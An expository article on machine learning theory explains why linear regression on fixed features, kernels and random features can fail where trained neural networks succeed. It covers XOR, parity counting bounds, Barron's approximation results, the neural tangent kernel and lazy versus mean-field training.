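# Fixed Feature Maps and Learned Features: Why Linear Regression on Chosen Features Can Fail Where Neural Networks Succeed

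## What it means to fix features or to learn them

Supervised learning means fitting a function to labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the animals in them, and then applying the function to new inputs. Many methods do this in two stages. They turn the raw input into a list of numbers, called features, and then predict with a weighted sum of those features. These methods differ mainly in where the features come from. In some, a person chooses the features or draws them at random before looking at any labels, and the data determine only the weights. In a neural network, which is a function built from layers of simple units with adjustable connections, training also changes the units that compute the features. Fixed features make fitting easy because the problem has one best answer, which ordinary linear algebra can find. Learning the features loses this guarantee but lets training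 adapt them to the task. For some target functions, this means far less data or computation is needed, while for others it doesn't help or does harm.

### Linear regression on a feature map

An input x is a vector of d numbers. A feature map φ turns it into p numbers, φ₁(x) to φₚ(x), and a linear predictor on them has the form f(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + … + aₚφₚ(x). The predictor is linear in the weights a, but the features can be nonlinear functions of x. For example, if x is a single number and the features are 1, x, x² and x³, the predictor is a cubic, and fitting it is still linear regression.

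Given N training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), linear regression picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². Ridge regression adds a penalty λ(a₁² + … + aₚ²) with λ > 0, which keeps the weights small and makes the answer unique even when p exceeds N. Put the features of all the examples into a matrix Φ with N rows and p columns, and the ridge solution is

a = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ Φᵀy.

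The labels y appear once, at the far right. Everything to their left depends only on the inputs and could be computed before any of them were labelled, so the predictions are a linear function of the labels. This is a precise sense in which the features are fixed.

The same predictor can be written without referring to individual features. Define the kernel K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), the inner product of two feature vectors. Then f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where c = (K + λI)⁻¹y and K now stands for the N × N table of kernel values between training inputs. A kernel method is linear prediction in this form. Since the predictor depends on the features only through K, p may be huge or infinite. For example, the kernel (1 + x·x′)⁵ corresponds to a list of all products of up to five input coordinates. With d = 200, that list has about 2.9 billion entries, but evaluating the kernel takes only a little over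 200 multiplications. However, the table has N² entries, and solving for c directly takes on the order of N³ operations.

Random features approximate a kernel with a short explicit list of features. Rahimi and Recht showed how to do this in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) for kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′. The Fourier transform of such a kernel, suitably scaled, is a probability distribution. The method draws p frequency vectors wⱼ from this distribution and p phases bⱼ uniformly between 0 and 2π, and uses the features √(2/p) cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). The inner products of these features equal the kernel on average, and on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/ε) features bring the error below ε for all pairs of points in a bounded region at once. For the Gaussian kernel, the frequency vectors are also Gaussian. Ridge regression on these features then approximates the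 kernel method, but requires solving a p × p system instead of an N × N one.

### The two-layer network

The simplest neural network that can learn features is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to p.

Each term is a hidden unit that takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset bⱼ, and applies a fixed nonlinear function s, such as max(0, t). If the wⱼ and bⱼ are frozen, s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) is a fixed feature φⱼ(x), and training only the aⱼ is linear regression. Rahimi and Recht's construction is this network with a cosine for s and random frozen inner weights.

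Now let the wⱼ move as well. Gradient descent changes each weight a little at a time in the direction that lowers the error. Write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i. Up to a constant factor, the derivatives of the squared error are

- for aⱼ: Σᵢ rᵢ s(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ)
- for wⱼ: Σᵢ rᵢ aⱼ s′(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) xᵢ

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, derives the same pair for a network with one more nonlinearity at the output. The expression for wⱼ is a weighted sum of training inputs, and its coefficients depend on the errors rᵢ and therefore on the labels. So the same inputs with different labels lead to different features. In some very wide networks, however, the features barely change during training, so the trained network is close to a kernel method.

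Changing the features during training does not necessarily improve them. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares a network's features after one step of training with its initial features. In the resulting phase diagram, the learned features generalize better than the initial ones in some regions and worse in others, depending partly on the data distribution.

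### XOR on four points

The classic small example is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two input bits, u and v, and assigns the label 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The points (0,0) and (1,1) therefore have label 0, while (1,0) and (0,1) have label 1.

No linear function of u and v separates the labels. For any g(u, v) = αu + βv + γ, the sums g(0,0) + g(1,1) and g(1,0) + g(0,1) both equal α + β + 2γ. Separating the classes would require both values in one sum to lie above some threshold and both values in the other to lie at or below it, which would make the sums unequal. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, gave essentially this argument, as four inequalities, for the opposite function. The least-squares linear fit to XOR is the constant 1/2, with a mean squared error of 1/4, the same as the best prediction that ignores the inputs.

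One extra feature repairs this. Add the product uv, and u + v − 2uv gives 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four points, with no error. A person who knows the target can put the product on the list by hand. A network can also construct it, for instance as

f(u, v) = max(0, u + v) − 2 max(0, u + v − 1).

On the four points, the first hidden unit equals u + v and the second equals uv, so the network computes the same formula.

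Training does find such solutions. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, trained a network with one hidden unit plus direct connections from the inputs to the output. In the run they describe, the network solved XOR after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. After training, the hidden unit switched on only when both inputs were off. This feature is (1 − u)(1 − v) = 1 − u − v + uv, which is the product uv plus linear terms that the direct connections can cancel. They repeated the experiment hundreds of times in several versions, and training got stuck only twice.

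XOR is weaker evidence for learned features than its fame suggests, because fixed features can fit it even though linear regression on the raw inputs can't. Any four features whose values on the four points are linearly independent will fit every possible labelling of those points, and random features usually meet this condition. Fixed features become harder to choose when the number of bits grows and nobody knows which products of bits to include.

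### What fixing the features buys

With the features frozen, the squared error is a convex function of the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues describe it as a bowl with only one minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches that minimum from any starting point, and for ridge regression the formula above gives it directly. Running the same regression on the same data therefore always gives the same answer.

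Training the hidden units destroys this property, as the XOR network above shows. Swapping its two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so both settings of the weights have zero error. If the error were convex, the setting halfway between them would also have zero error. At that setting, both units have output weight −1/2 and offset −1/2, and the network computes −max(0, u + v − 1/2). Its mean squared error is about 1.69, far worse than that of always predicting 1/2. So there are at least two separate good solutions with much higher error between them, and where training ends can depend on where it starts.

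In the closed-form solution, the matrix factorisation doesn't depend on the labels, so it can be reused for any number of prediction tasks on the same inputs. Leave-one-out cross-validation also takes little extra computation. If example i were left out of the fit, ridge regression's error on it would be (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(1 − Hᵢᵢ), where f is fitted to all N examples and H = Φ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ, so a single fit gives all N held-out errors. Theorists can also analyse an explicit solution directly, which is partly why much more is known about fixed features than about trained networks.

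What convexity guarantees is the best combination of the features on the list. If the list is poor, the guarantee is worth little.

### From the perceptron to random features

The oldest learning machine of this kind had fixed random features. Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) described a retina of sensory points connected to a layer of association units. In the simplified version, each unit took its input from randomly located points on the retina and fired when the sum reached a fixed threshold. Learning changed the strength of the units' output but not their input connections, so the machine was a two-layer network with fixed wⱼ.

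*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) defines a perceptron as a device that can compute any thresholded weighted sum of a given set of features, and asks what such a device can compute with reasonable resources. Its standard hard case is parity, which asks whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. XOR is parity on two bits. Minsky and Papert had proved in 1967 that any perceptron for parity needs at least one feature that depends on all n bits. If the features are products of the bits, it needs all 2ⁿ products, counting the constant. The exact formula extends the one for XOR by giving each product of k bits the coefficient (−2)ᵏ⁻¹. For n = 20, there are about a million products, and the largest coefficient is 524,288 in absolute value.

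This theorem limits how few bits each feature may depend on, and it shows that one particular list is terrible for parity. Other lists work well. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, parity is a single feature, the product of all of them. Parity can also be computed by adding n features with alternating signs, where the k-th feature is 1 when at least k bits are on and 0 otherwise. Any one known target is easy for a fixed list designed for it, so a serious lower bound has to cover a whole class of targets that must all use the same list. Minsky and Papert thought that adjusting weights could be valuable when the features suited the task, and gave Arthur Samuel's checkers program as an example, but they expected little from a general-purpose list applied to a hard problem.

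Training the hidden units still required a method, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised one. Back-propagation applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards, and obtains the derivatives for all the weights with about as much computation as running the network forwards. The paper contrasts this with perceptrons, whose units have input connections fixed by hand and so "do not learn representations". In one of its examples, a network with two hidden units learned to detect whether a string of six bits is symmetric about its middle, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible strings. Each hidden unit's weights at mirror positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric string gave a weighted sum of zero. The three sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so every other string gave a nonzero sum.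 In the 1985 experiments on parity, training produced the counting features described above.

Fixed features then came back into use for a long period. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) opened the period of the support vector machine, a kernel method for classification that chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and reported good results on character recognition. These machines were slow to train on large data sets. Rahimi and Recht noted in 2007 that training one on half a million examples could take days. On a forest-cover data set with 522,000 examples, the exact method took 44 hours and misclassified 2.2% of test points. Ridge regression on one kind of random feature, which records the cell of a randomly shifted grid that an input falls into, matched that error in 25 minutes. The cosine features took 71 minutes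 and misclassified 11.6%. Rahimi and Recht explain that the grid features preserve locality, which helps on this task. The performance of fixed features can therefore depend heavily on which features are chosen.

### Three costs, and why universal approximation settles none

Comparisons between fixed and learned features use three measures: the number of features p, the number of training examples N, and computing time. A method can easily need little of one and an impractical amount of another.

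A kernel method may use infinitely many features and still run in time that depends on N. Using many features does not necessarily require a lot of data either. Guyon, Boser and Vapnik showed that very high-dimensional polynomial classifiers of high degree can learn from a small training set when the method maximises the margin, and that they can generalize better than classifiers of lower capacity. A network may need only two hidden units, as in the symmetry task, but nothing guarantees how long gradient descent will take to find them. Extra units can shorten the search. In the 1985 experiments, going from 2 hidden units to 32 cut the average number of presentations needed to learn XOR from about 245 to about 120. Minsky and Papert had already wanted to know how fast a machine learned, complaining that a proof of eventual convergence means little for a machine with finitely many states,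 since trying every setting in turn would also eventually find a solution.

The best-known theorem about neural networks is universal approximation. In the form Hanada gives, for any continuous function on the cube [0,1]ᵈ and any tolerance ε, some two-layer network with a sigmoid (a smooth step) for s stays within ε of the function everywhere on the cube. This doesn't answer any of the questions above. As Hanada points out, the theorem doesn't give the number of units needed, which can be enormous, or guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights. It also doesn't involve data, since it assumes that the target is known.

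Fixed features can also be universal approximators, so universal approximation alone is not a reason to prefer networks. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ products of subsets of those bits. Many kernel methods can approximate any continuous function given enough examples. Even a crude grid works if each axis is cut into small enough intervals, with one feature per cell and the heights fitted by regression. With ten intervals per axis and d = 20, that takes 10²⁰ features.

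Hanada argues that networks may need fewer basis functions because theirs can change with the target. This is plausible, and the XOR and symmetry networks are consistent with it. But establishing this advantage requires both a small network for a given target and a proof that no moderately long fixed list of basis functions would do as well.

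## Why any fixed list of features runs out

Weighted sums of p features form a space of at most p dimensions. Many natural classes of targets contain far more than p mutually uncorrelated functions, so a p-dimensional space cannot contain them all. Any list of p features therefore leaves most of those targets almost entirely unexplained, which can be proved in a few lines of linear algebra.

### The counting argument

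Let the inputs x come from a probability distribution P. Let ⟨f, g⟩ be the average of f(x)g(x) over P, and let ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. The mean squared error of a predictor f on a target e is ‖e − f‖². Functions e₁, …, e_M are orthonormal if ‖eⱼ‖ = 1 for every j and ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ = 0 whenever i ≠ j. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1 on each eⱼ, so 1 is the baseline error for a learner that has learned nothing about the target.

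Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that no p-dimensional space comes within squared distance 1/2 of all the functions in an orthonormal set of 2p. His proof works for any number M of targets. Let g₁, …, g_q be an orthonormal basis of the space that the features span, so that q ≤ p. The best approximation to eⱼ within this space is its projection, whose squared length is Σᵢ⟨eⱼ, gᵢ⟩². This is the share of the target that the features capture, and the error is 1 minus that share. Adding up the shares over all M targets and swapping the order of the sums gives

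Σⱼ Σᵢ ⟨eⱼ, gᵢ⟩² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨eⱼ, gᵢ⟩² ≤ Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² = q ≤ p.

The inequality is Bessel's, which bounds the sum of the squared components of gᵢ along orthonormal directions by its squared length. Dividing by M shows that p features capture at most p/M of a target on average, so the average error is at least 1 − p/M. When M = 2p, the average error is at least 1/2, so at least one target has an error of at least 1/2, which is Barron's lemma. The bound can't be improved, because a list of p of the targets captures those p completely and the rest not at all.

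Parities show how large a fixed list may need to be. If d bits are written as +1 and −1 and P is uniform, the product of two different parities is another parity, which averages to zero, so all of them are orthonormal. There are 2,118,760 parities of 5 bits among 50, and 100,000 features capture at most 4.7% of their variance on average. The shares captured add up to at most 100,000, so at most 200,000 parities, or 9.4%, can have half or more of their variance captured. Bringing the average error down to 0.1 takes at least 1.9 million features.

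A small network can compute any one of these parities, since the counting features for five bits take only five step units. But there is a proof that no moderately long fixed list of features works for all of them. Whether gradient descent can find the five relevant bits is a separate question about sparse Boolean targets.

The targets don't have to be exactly orthogonal. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a version for any M functions of length 1. If the average error is ε, then

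p ≥ M(1 − ε) / (1 + √(Σ ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩²)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different targets. If no two targets have an inner product larger than 1/M in size, the denominator stays below 2 and the bound loses at most half its strength. Hsu's version also allows a random list, with p as its expected dimension. Drawing features at random is therefore no way out, as long as the draw ignores the target.

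### Smooth targets

Barron wanted to compare networks with fixed lists on smooth functions of real inputs, which are closer to ordinary regression problems than parities are. Take functions on the cube [0,1]ᵈ and think of each as a mixture of waves, with amplitude |f̃(w)| at frequency w. Barron measured roughness by

C_f = ∫ |w| |f̃(w)| dw,

where |w| stands for the largest value of |w·x| on the cube. A function with a lot of high-frequency content has a large C_f. His class consists of all functions with C_f at most some constant C.

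For any p fixed functions, Barron's Theorem 6 shows that some member of the class is at a root-mean-square distance of at least κ(C/d)(1/p)^(1/d) from every weighted sum of them, where κ is a universal constant no smaller than about 1/214. The smallest worst-case distance that any list of p functions can achieve is the Kolmogorov p-width of the class. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) notes that the definition of this width does not require the approximation to depend linearly on the target. The bound therefore holds however the weights are chosen, even with perfect knowledge of the target.

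With p sigmoid units whose inner weights may depend on the target, the mean squared error is at most (2C)²/p, so using ten times as many units cuts the bound tenfold. Squaring the distance in Theorem 6, so that it can be compared with this bound, gives a rate of p^(−2/d) for fixed functions. At d = 20 this is p^(−1/10), so cutting the squared error tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times as many fixed functions.

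The proof of Theorem 6 applies the lemma to cosines. The functions cos(2πk·x), where k is a vector of non-negative whole numbers, are orthogonal on the cube. The number of these functions for which the entries of k add up to at most m is the binomial coefficient (m+d choose d), which grows very fast when d is large. Multiplying each one by C/(2πm) brings it into the class. Once there are at least 2p of them, the lemma implies that at least one is a distance of C/(4πm) or more from every linear combination of the p fixed features, and m only has to grow like d·p^(1/d) to supply that many. In high dimensions, there are so many different waves at moderate frequencies that a fixed list of features can't approximate them all well.

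The constants in the theorem are loose, so at d = 20 its lower bound for fixed functions exceeds the upper bound for networks only when p is above about 550 million. Applying the lemma directly shows a gap at a much smaller p. There are 230,230 cosines whose frequency vectors have entries adding up to at most 6, so for any list of 100,000 functions, some target in the class has a squared error of at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ C². A network with 100,000 units has a squared error of at most 4 × 10⁻⁵ C².

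That comparison favors the network, since each unit has its own inner weights. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2002), in *Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation*, argue for comparing equal numbers of adjustable parameters. The network above has about 2.2 million. A fixed list of that length still leaves a worst-case error of at least 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ C², about twice the network's bound, so the network keeps an advantage at this size, but a much smaller one. The advantage grows with p because the network's bound falls faster than the fixed list's.

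Kůrková and Sanguineti also found two slips in how Barron presented the comparison. His discussion leaves out the factor d in the lower bound, and it compares a result for a ball with one for a cube, although the volume of the unit ball approaches zero as d grows. The conclusion still holds because Theorem 6 includes the factor and Barron's general upper bound also applies to the cube, with |w| defined as above.

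There are more serious limits on what the smooth case proves. In one or two dimensions the rate p^(−2/d) is no slower than 1/p, and Barron claims an advantage only from three dimensions up. Classical fixed expansions also reach a squared error of order 1/p if the target has about d/2 square-integrable derivatives, though Barron adds that they still need too many terms to be used directly when d is large. C may also grow exponentially with d, in which case the network needs exponentially many units too. For this reason Kůrková and Sanguineti call the common label "dimension-independent" misleading. But Barron gives many examples where C stays moderate, such as a decision tree with m nodes on d bits, for which C is at most πmd.

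### Sampling units to suit the target

Barron's 1/p bound for networks comes from a sampling argument that he credits to the mathematician Bernard Maurey. It starts by writing the target as an average,

f(x) − f(0) = average of g_w(x), with w drawn from a distribution Λ.

Each g_w is a shifted and scaled cosine whose absolute value never exceeds C, and Λ has density proportional to |w||f̃(w)|. If we draw p frequencies independently from Λ and average the p cosines, the result at every x has the right expected value and a variance of at most C²/p, so the expected mean squared error is also at most C²/p. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected error, so a good set of p units exists. To get from cosines to sigmoids, Barron replaces each cosine with a sum of step functions and each step with a very steep sigmoid. The total height of the steps can reach 2C, so the bound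 becomes (2C)²/p.

This closely resembles Rahimi and Recht's random features, but they draw features from a distribution that depends only on the kernel, so the same features must work for every target. Λ is built from the target's Fourier transform, and each g_w also uses the target's phase at frequency w, so sampling from Λ requires already knowing a great deal about the target.

Kůrková and Sanguineti describe the contrast as one between fixed-basis and variable-basis approximation. Their starkest example is a network of sine units. The infinitely many functions sin(2πjx), for j = 1, 2, 3, ..., are orthogonal on [0,1]. A fixed list of p features, however large p is, can capture only a vanishing share of most of them, so its worst-case error is no better than that of predicting zero. A single sine unit with the right frequency fits any one of them exactly. The fixed list fails even with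 one input variable because the frequency is unlimited.

A milder version of this result holds for sigmoid units. Kůrková and Sanguineti show that for any fixed list of features, some single step unit, which indicates the side of a hyperplane on which x lies, is hard to approximate. Their lower bound again shows the curse of dimensionality. *Spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks and linear methods* (2021) makes this more precise by bounding the width of two-layer networks from above and below. The bounds depend on the eigenvalues of a kernel formed by averaging over random units of the same type. The more slowly these eigenvalues fall, the more a fixed list leaves out.

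### Why kernels don't escape

The counting argument also limits kernel methods, even though a kernel can represent infinitely many features. With N training examples, the fitted predictor is a weighted sum of the N functions K(xᵢ, ·), which depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so N takes the place of p. Hsu shows that if a kernel method has an expected squared error of at most ε on every one of M orthonormal targets, then N must be at least (1 − ε)M. For the five-bit parities and ε = 0.1, that is 1.9 million examples.

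Far fewer examples are enough to identify the target parity. Two different parities agree on a random input with probability 1/2, so a given wrong parity matches 40 labels with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Checking all 2,118,760 candidates against 40 noiseless examples would therefore identify the right one, with less than a two-in-a-million chance that any wrong candidate also fits. The kernel method struggles because its predictions are confined to N dimensions, even when N labels are more than enough to determine the target.

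Choosing the inputs carefully doesn't help, because Hsu's bound holds for any inputs chosen before the labels arrive. Other methods do extremely well under these conditions. One starts with all 50 bits set to +1 and flips one at a time. The label changes exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the parity, so 50 queries reveal the subset. A kernel method given the same 50 labels captures at most 50/2,118,760 of each target on average. Hsu points out that efficient query algorithms for parities exist even when the labels are noisy.

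The choice of penalty often matters little. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) shows that the bound on the number of examples, N, applies to ridge regression, a hard cap on the length of the weight vector, and the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. In each case the solution lies in the span of the training examples' features. The bound does not apply to a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty favours solutions that use few features, so regression with it can learn any finite class from few examples if the list contains every target. The bound on the number of features, p, still applies, and the list would need about two million entries for the five-bit parities.

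Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, apply the same counting argument to kernels with N examples and to arbitrary feature maps of length p. Their targets add a small product of a few unknown coordinates to a simple linear part. When N or p is smaller than required, these methods miss the product for at least 99% of the targets in the class.

### Large weights instead of many features

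Another version of the argument limits the size of the weights instead of the number of features or examples. There can be infinitely many features, scaled so that ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ 1 for every x, but the weight vector a must have length at most B. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) uses this set of predictors to define what a kernel can learn, because on the order of B²/ε² examples are enough to learn any of them to within error ε.

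Let vⱼ be the average of eⱼ(x)φ(x) over the inputs. The inner product of the target eⱼ with a predictor f(x) = a·φ(x) is a·vⱼ, which is at most B‖vⱼ‖. Applying Bessel's inequality to one feature at a time shows that the ‖vⱼ‖² add up to at most 1 over all M targets, so the average of ‖vⱼ‖ is at most 1/√M. Since

‖eⱼ − f‖² = 1 − 2⟨eⱼ, f⟩ + ‖f‖² ≥ 1 − 2B‖vⱼ‖,

the average error is at least 1 − 2B/√M, even if each target gets its own best weights. For the five-bit parities, √M is about 1,456, and an average error of 0.1 requires B to be at least about 655. More generally B² has to be of order M, so the standard guarantee again asks for a number of examples of order M or more.

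Kamath and colleagues connect the length of the weights to the number of features by showing that roughly B² random features can approximate a kernel predictor with weights of length B, up to factors that depend on the error. So if small weights were enough, a short list of features would be too, and the counting argument rules that out. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly shows that in high dimension, random-feature models with bounded norm approximate smooth targets much worse than two-layer networks do, even with infinitely many features.

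### What the argument assumes

The counting bound applies when someone must choose the list without knowing which of M unrelated targets they will have to fit. If they know the target, they can include it as a feature, and the bound becomes trivial. Partial knowledge also shortens the list. Someone who knows that the five relevant bits are all among the first ten needs only 252 features, and someone who knows that the bits are consecutive needs 46.

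The features also have to be chosen before the labels are seen. In practice, people often try several kernels and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data, which uses the labels to some extent. This weakens the bound only gradually. The share captured by the best of ten lists is at most the sum of the shares captured by all ten, so choosing among ten lists of 100,000 features is no better than having one list of a million. With exponentially many lists, the sum can be too large to give a useful limit, and training a network's hidden units amounts to searching among that many lists.

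The choice of squared error matters because a large squared error doesn't imply many wrong labels. A classifier only has to get the sign right. Suppose f has the correct sign everywhere, with size 1 on 99% of inputs and size 1,000 on the rest. It classifies every input correctly, yet even after the best rescaling it captures only 1.2% of the target.

Kamath and colleagues explain why strong bounds for classification are hard to prove. A proof that some explicit class needs more than polynomially many features, even when a small fraction of labels may be wrong, would also prove that certain two-layer circuits of threshold gates must be very large. That was a long-standing open problem in complexity theory when they wrote. Dimension complexity, which requires every sign to be right, can be exponentially larger than the number of features needed when some errors are allowed. The difficulty partly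 disappears when the weights are bounded. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), is the usual training loss for support vector machines and penalises even correct answers when they are too close to zero. By the derivation above, its average over the M targets is at least 1 − B/√M.

The bound p/M is an average over all M targets, weighted equally, which makes it stronger than a worst-case bound for that class. But if the targets that people care about cluster in a few directions, a list that covers those directions will do well however large M is. Barron's Theorem 6 is weaker in this respect because it guarantees only one bad target for each list. A smooth function chosen for a practical reason may be very different from the cosine that the list approximates badly. Whether the targets are orthogonal also depends on the input distribution, so changing the distribution can change M.

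### Existence is not training

A lower bound on fixed features doesn't by itself show that networks do better, because the same counting argument applies to classes that no method can learn. That requires a separate proof, and Barron showed only that good networks exist. His proof constructs them by sampling units from a distribution that a learner doesn't have.

The main obstacle is computation, not limited data. With N examples, Barron cites an error bound of order C²/p + (pd/N) log N for suitably estimated networks with p units. The best choice of p makes this about C√((d/N) log N), so N need not be exponential in d unless C is. But the bound assumes that the network has already been estimated, which requires searching over the inner weights. Using a result of Lee Jones, Barron showed that it is enough to add units one at a time, which makes each search much smaller. The error surface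 for each new unit can still have many local minima. He wrote that no known algorithm provably gives accurate estimates for this class in time polynomial in d, and concluded that his result avoids the curse of dimensionality in accuracy "but not in terms of computational complexity."

The same bound also limits what a network with trainable hidden units can learn if training barely changes those units. Its predictions then stay close to a space of functions determined by its initial weights, which were set without using the labels.

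## When a trained network is still a fixed-feature method

When training barely moves a network's weights, the output is almost a linear function of them, and a first-order expansion shows which fixed features the network uses.

### Tangent features and the tangent kernel

Put all the weights of a network into one vector θ, with initial value θ₀. Near θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

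where ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ. Its features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), its adjustable coefficients are the displacements θ − θ₀, and the initial output f(x; θ₀) is a fixed offset. None of the features depends on the labels.

Take a two-layer network f(x) = α Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x) with m hidden units, no offsets inside the units, and a multiplier α on the output. Its tangent features are

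- for aⱼ: α s(wⱼ·x)
- for wⱼ: α aⱼ s′(wⱼ·x) x, which is a list of d numbers

The m features for the aⱼ are the random features that a network with a frozen hidden layer would use. Training the hidden layer as well adds md more features, which are also fixed, so p = m(d + 1). With m = 1,000 and d = 50, the number of features grows from 1,000 to 51,000. By the counting bound, the maximum share of variance they can capture, averaged over the five-bit parities on 50 bits, rises from 0.05% to 2.4%.

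The inner product of two tangent feature vectors is the tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = α² Σⱼ [s(wⱼ·x) s(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ² s′(wⱼ·x) s′(wⱼ·x′) x·x′].

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it to describe how the output of a real network changes during training. If gradient descent takes very small steps on half the mean squared error, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

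where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at the current weights. This equation is exact for any differentiable network, but it is hard to use because Kₜ changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues proved that this difficulty disappears in one limit. If the sum entering each layer carries a factor of one over the square root of the previous layer's width, then as the hidden layers widen, Kₜ approaches a fixed, non-random kernel and stays there for any fixed length of training on a finite data set.

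With a constant kernel, the equation is linear. The error on the training set splits into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and each component shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue divided by N. The architecture, initialization and inputs therefore determine before training which patterns the network will fit quickly and which slowly.

### Laziness comes from scale

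In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argue that the scale of the output, rather than the width of the network, freezes the features. They call this behaviour lazy training and argue that almost any differentiable model can show it.

We can see why in a model with a single weight w, whose output is α(w² − 1). The weight starts at 1, where the output is zero, and the target is 1. With α = 1, the weight has to move to 1.414, and the derivative of w² − 1 rises from 2 to 2.83. With α = 100, the weight only has to move to 1.005, and the derivative changes by 0.5%. The linearized model, 2α(w − 1), would also put the weight at 1.005, where the true model's output is 1.0025, very close to the target. So when α is large, the model fits its target while its one tangent feature hardly changes.

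Chizat and colleagues prove the general version for a smooth model whose output is zero at initialization. They divide the loss by α² to keep the training speed comparable as α changes. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by order 1/α. The weights' path differs from that of the linearized model by order 1/α², and the two models' outputs differ by order 1/α. The zero initial output matters because a large α would otherwise magnify it. They get it by pairing each hidden unit with a second unit that has the same inner weights and the opposite output weight.

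In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeat one of these experiments, training a network with 200 hidden units at two output multipliers. The inputs are two-dimensional, and the labels come from a network with three hidden units. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the three correct directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, though the training loss still drops.

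Large initial weights have the same effect as a large multiplier. If s(t) = max(0, t), doubling every weight in the two-layer network above multiplies its output by four. Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights in an experiment with 50 hidden units, 100 input dimensions and 1,000 examples. The test error rose as the initial weights grew, then levelled off at the error of the linearized model.

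Lazy training inherits some of the guarantees of linear regression. When the tangent features are rich enough to fit every training label, the training error provably converges to zero at an exponential rate. When they aren't, training converges to the best nearby solution and may miss much better weights further away.

### The same width under two scalings

The effect of width depends on the choice of α. Suppose that the aⱼ and the entries of wⱼ start at order 1, with random signs, and take one gradient step on one example with learning rate η. Each wⱼ moves by about ηα. The resulting change in the output is a sum of m terms, each with another factor of α. Because the step for wⱼ is proportional to aⱼ, each term contains aⱼ², so the terms all have the same sign and add up to about mηα². Changing the output by order 1 therefore requires η to be about 1/(mα²), which moves each hidden weight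 by about 1/(mα).

The two standard choices of α give the following orders of magnitude.

| | α = 1/√m | α = 1/m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output at initialization | 1 | 1/√m |
| Learning rate needed | 1 | m |
| Movement of each hidden weight | 1/√m | 1 |
| Second-order part of the output change | 1/√m | 1 |
| Limit as m grows | fixed tangent kernel | features keep changing |

With a million hidden units and α = 1/√m, each hidden weight moves by about 0.001. The output still changes by order 1 because the effects of a million small movements add up in the same direction. The second-order part of that change, which the linearization ignores, is about αm times the square of the movement, so it vanishes in the left column but not in the right.

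The two columns describe the same network with a different multiplier, since 1/√m is √m times 1/m. Widening a network under the 1/√m scaling therefore also increases its output relative to the 1/m version, and this growing multiplier makes the network lazy. Chizat and colleagues find that two-layer networks with suitably centred random weights become lazy whenever mα grows without limit. They also compared the two scalings on labels from a three-unit network in 100 dimensions. As m increased, networks with the 1/√m scaling generalized poorly, while the test error under the 1/m scaling stayed close to zero.

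The common statement that very wide networks are kernel methods is true only for some scalings, including the one that Jacot and colleagues analysed, with the amount of data and training held fixed. Simon and colleagues write that it is "now widely accepted that infinite-width neural networks can learn features."

The 1/m scaling leads to the mean-field limit. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treat the hidden units as particles whose positions are their weights. The network's output is an average over the particles, so it depends only on their distribution. In the limit, a differential equation describes how this distribution changes during training. In one test, the network had to separate two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean but different spreads. With 800 hidden units and d = 40, the equation closely predicted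 how the lengths of the hidden weight vectors were distributed during training.

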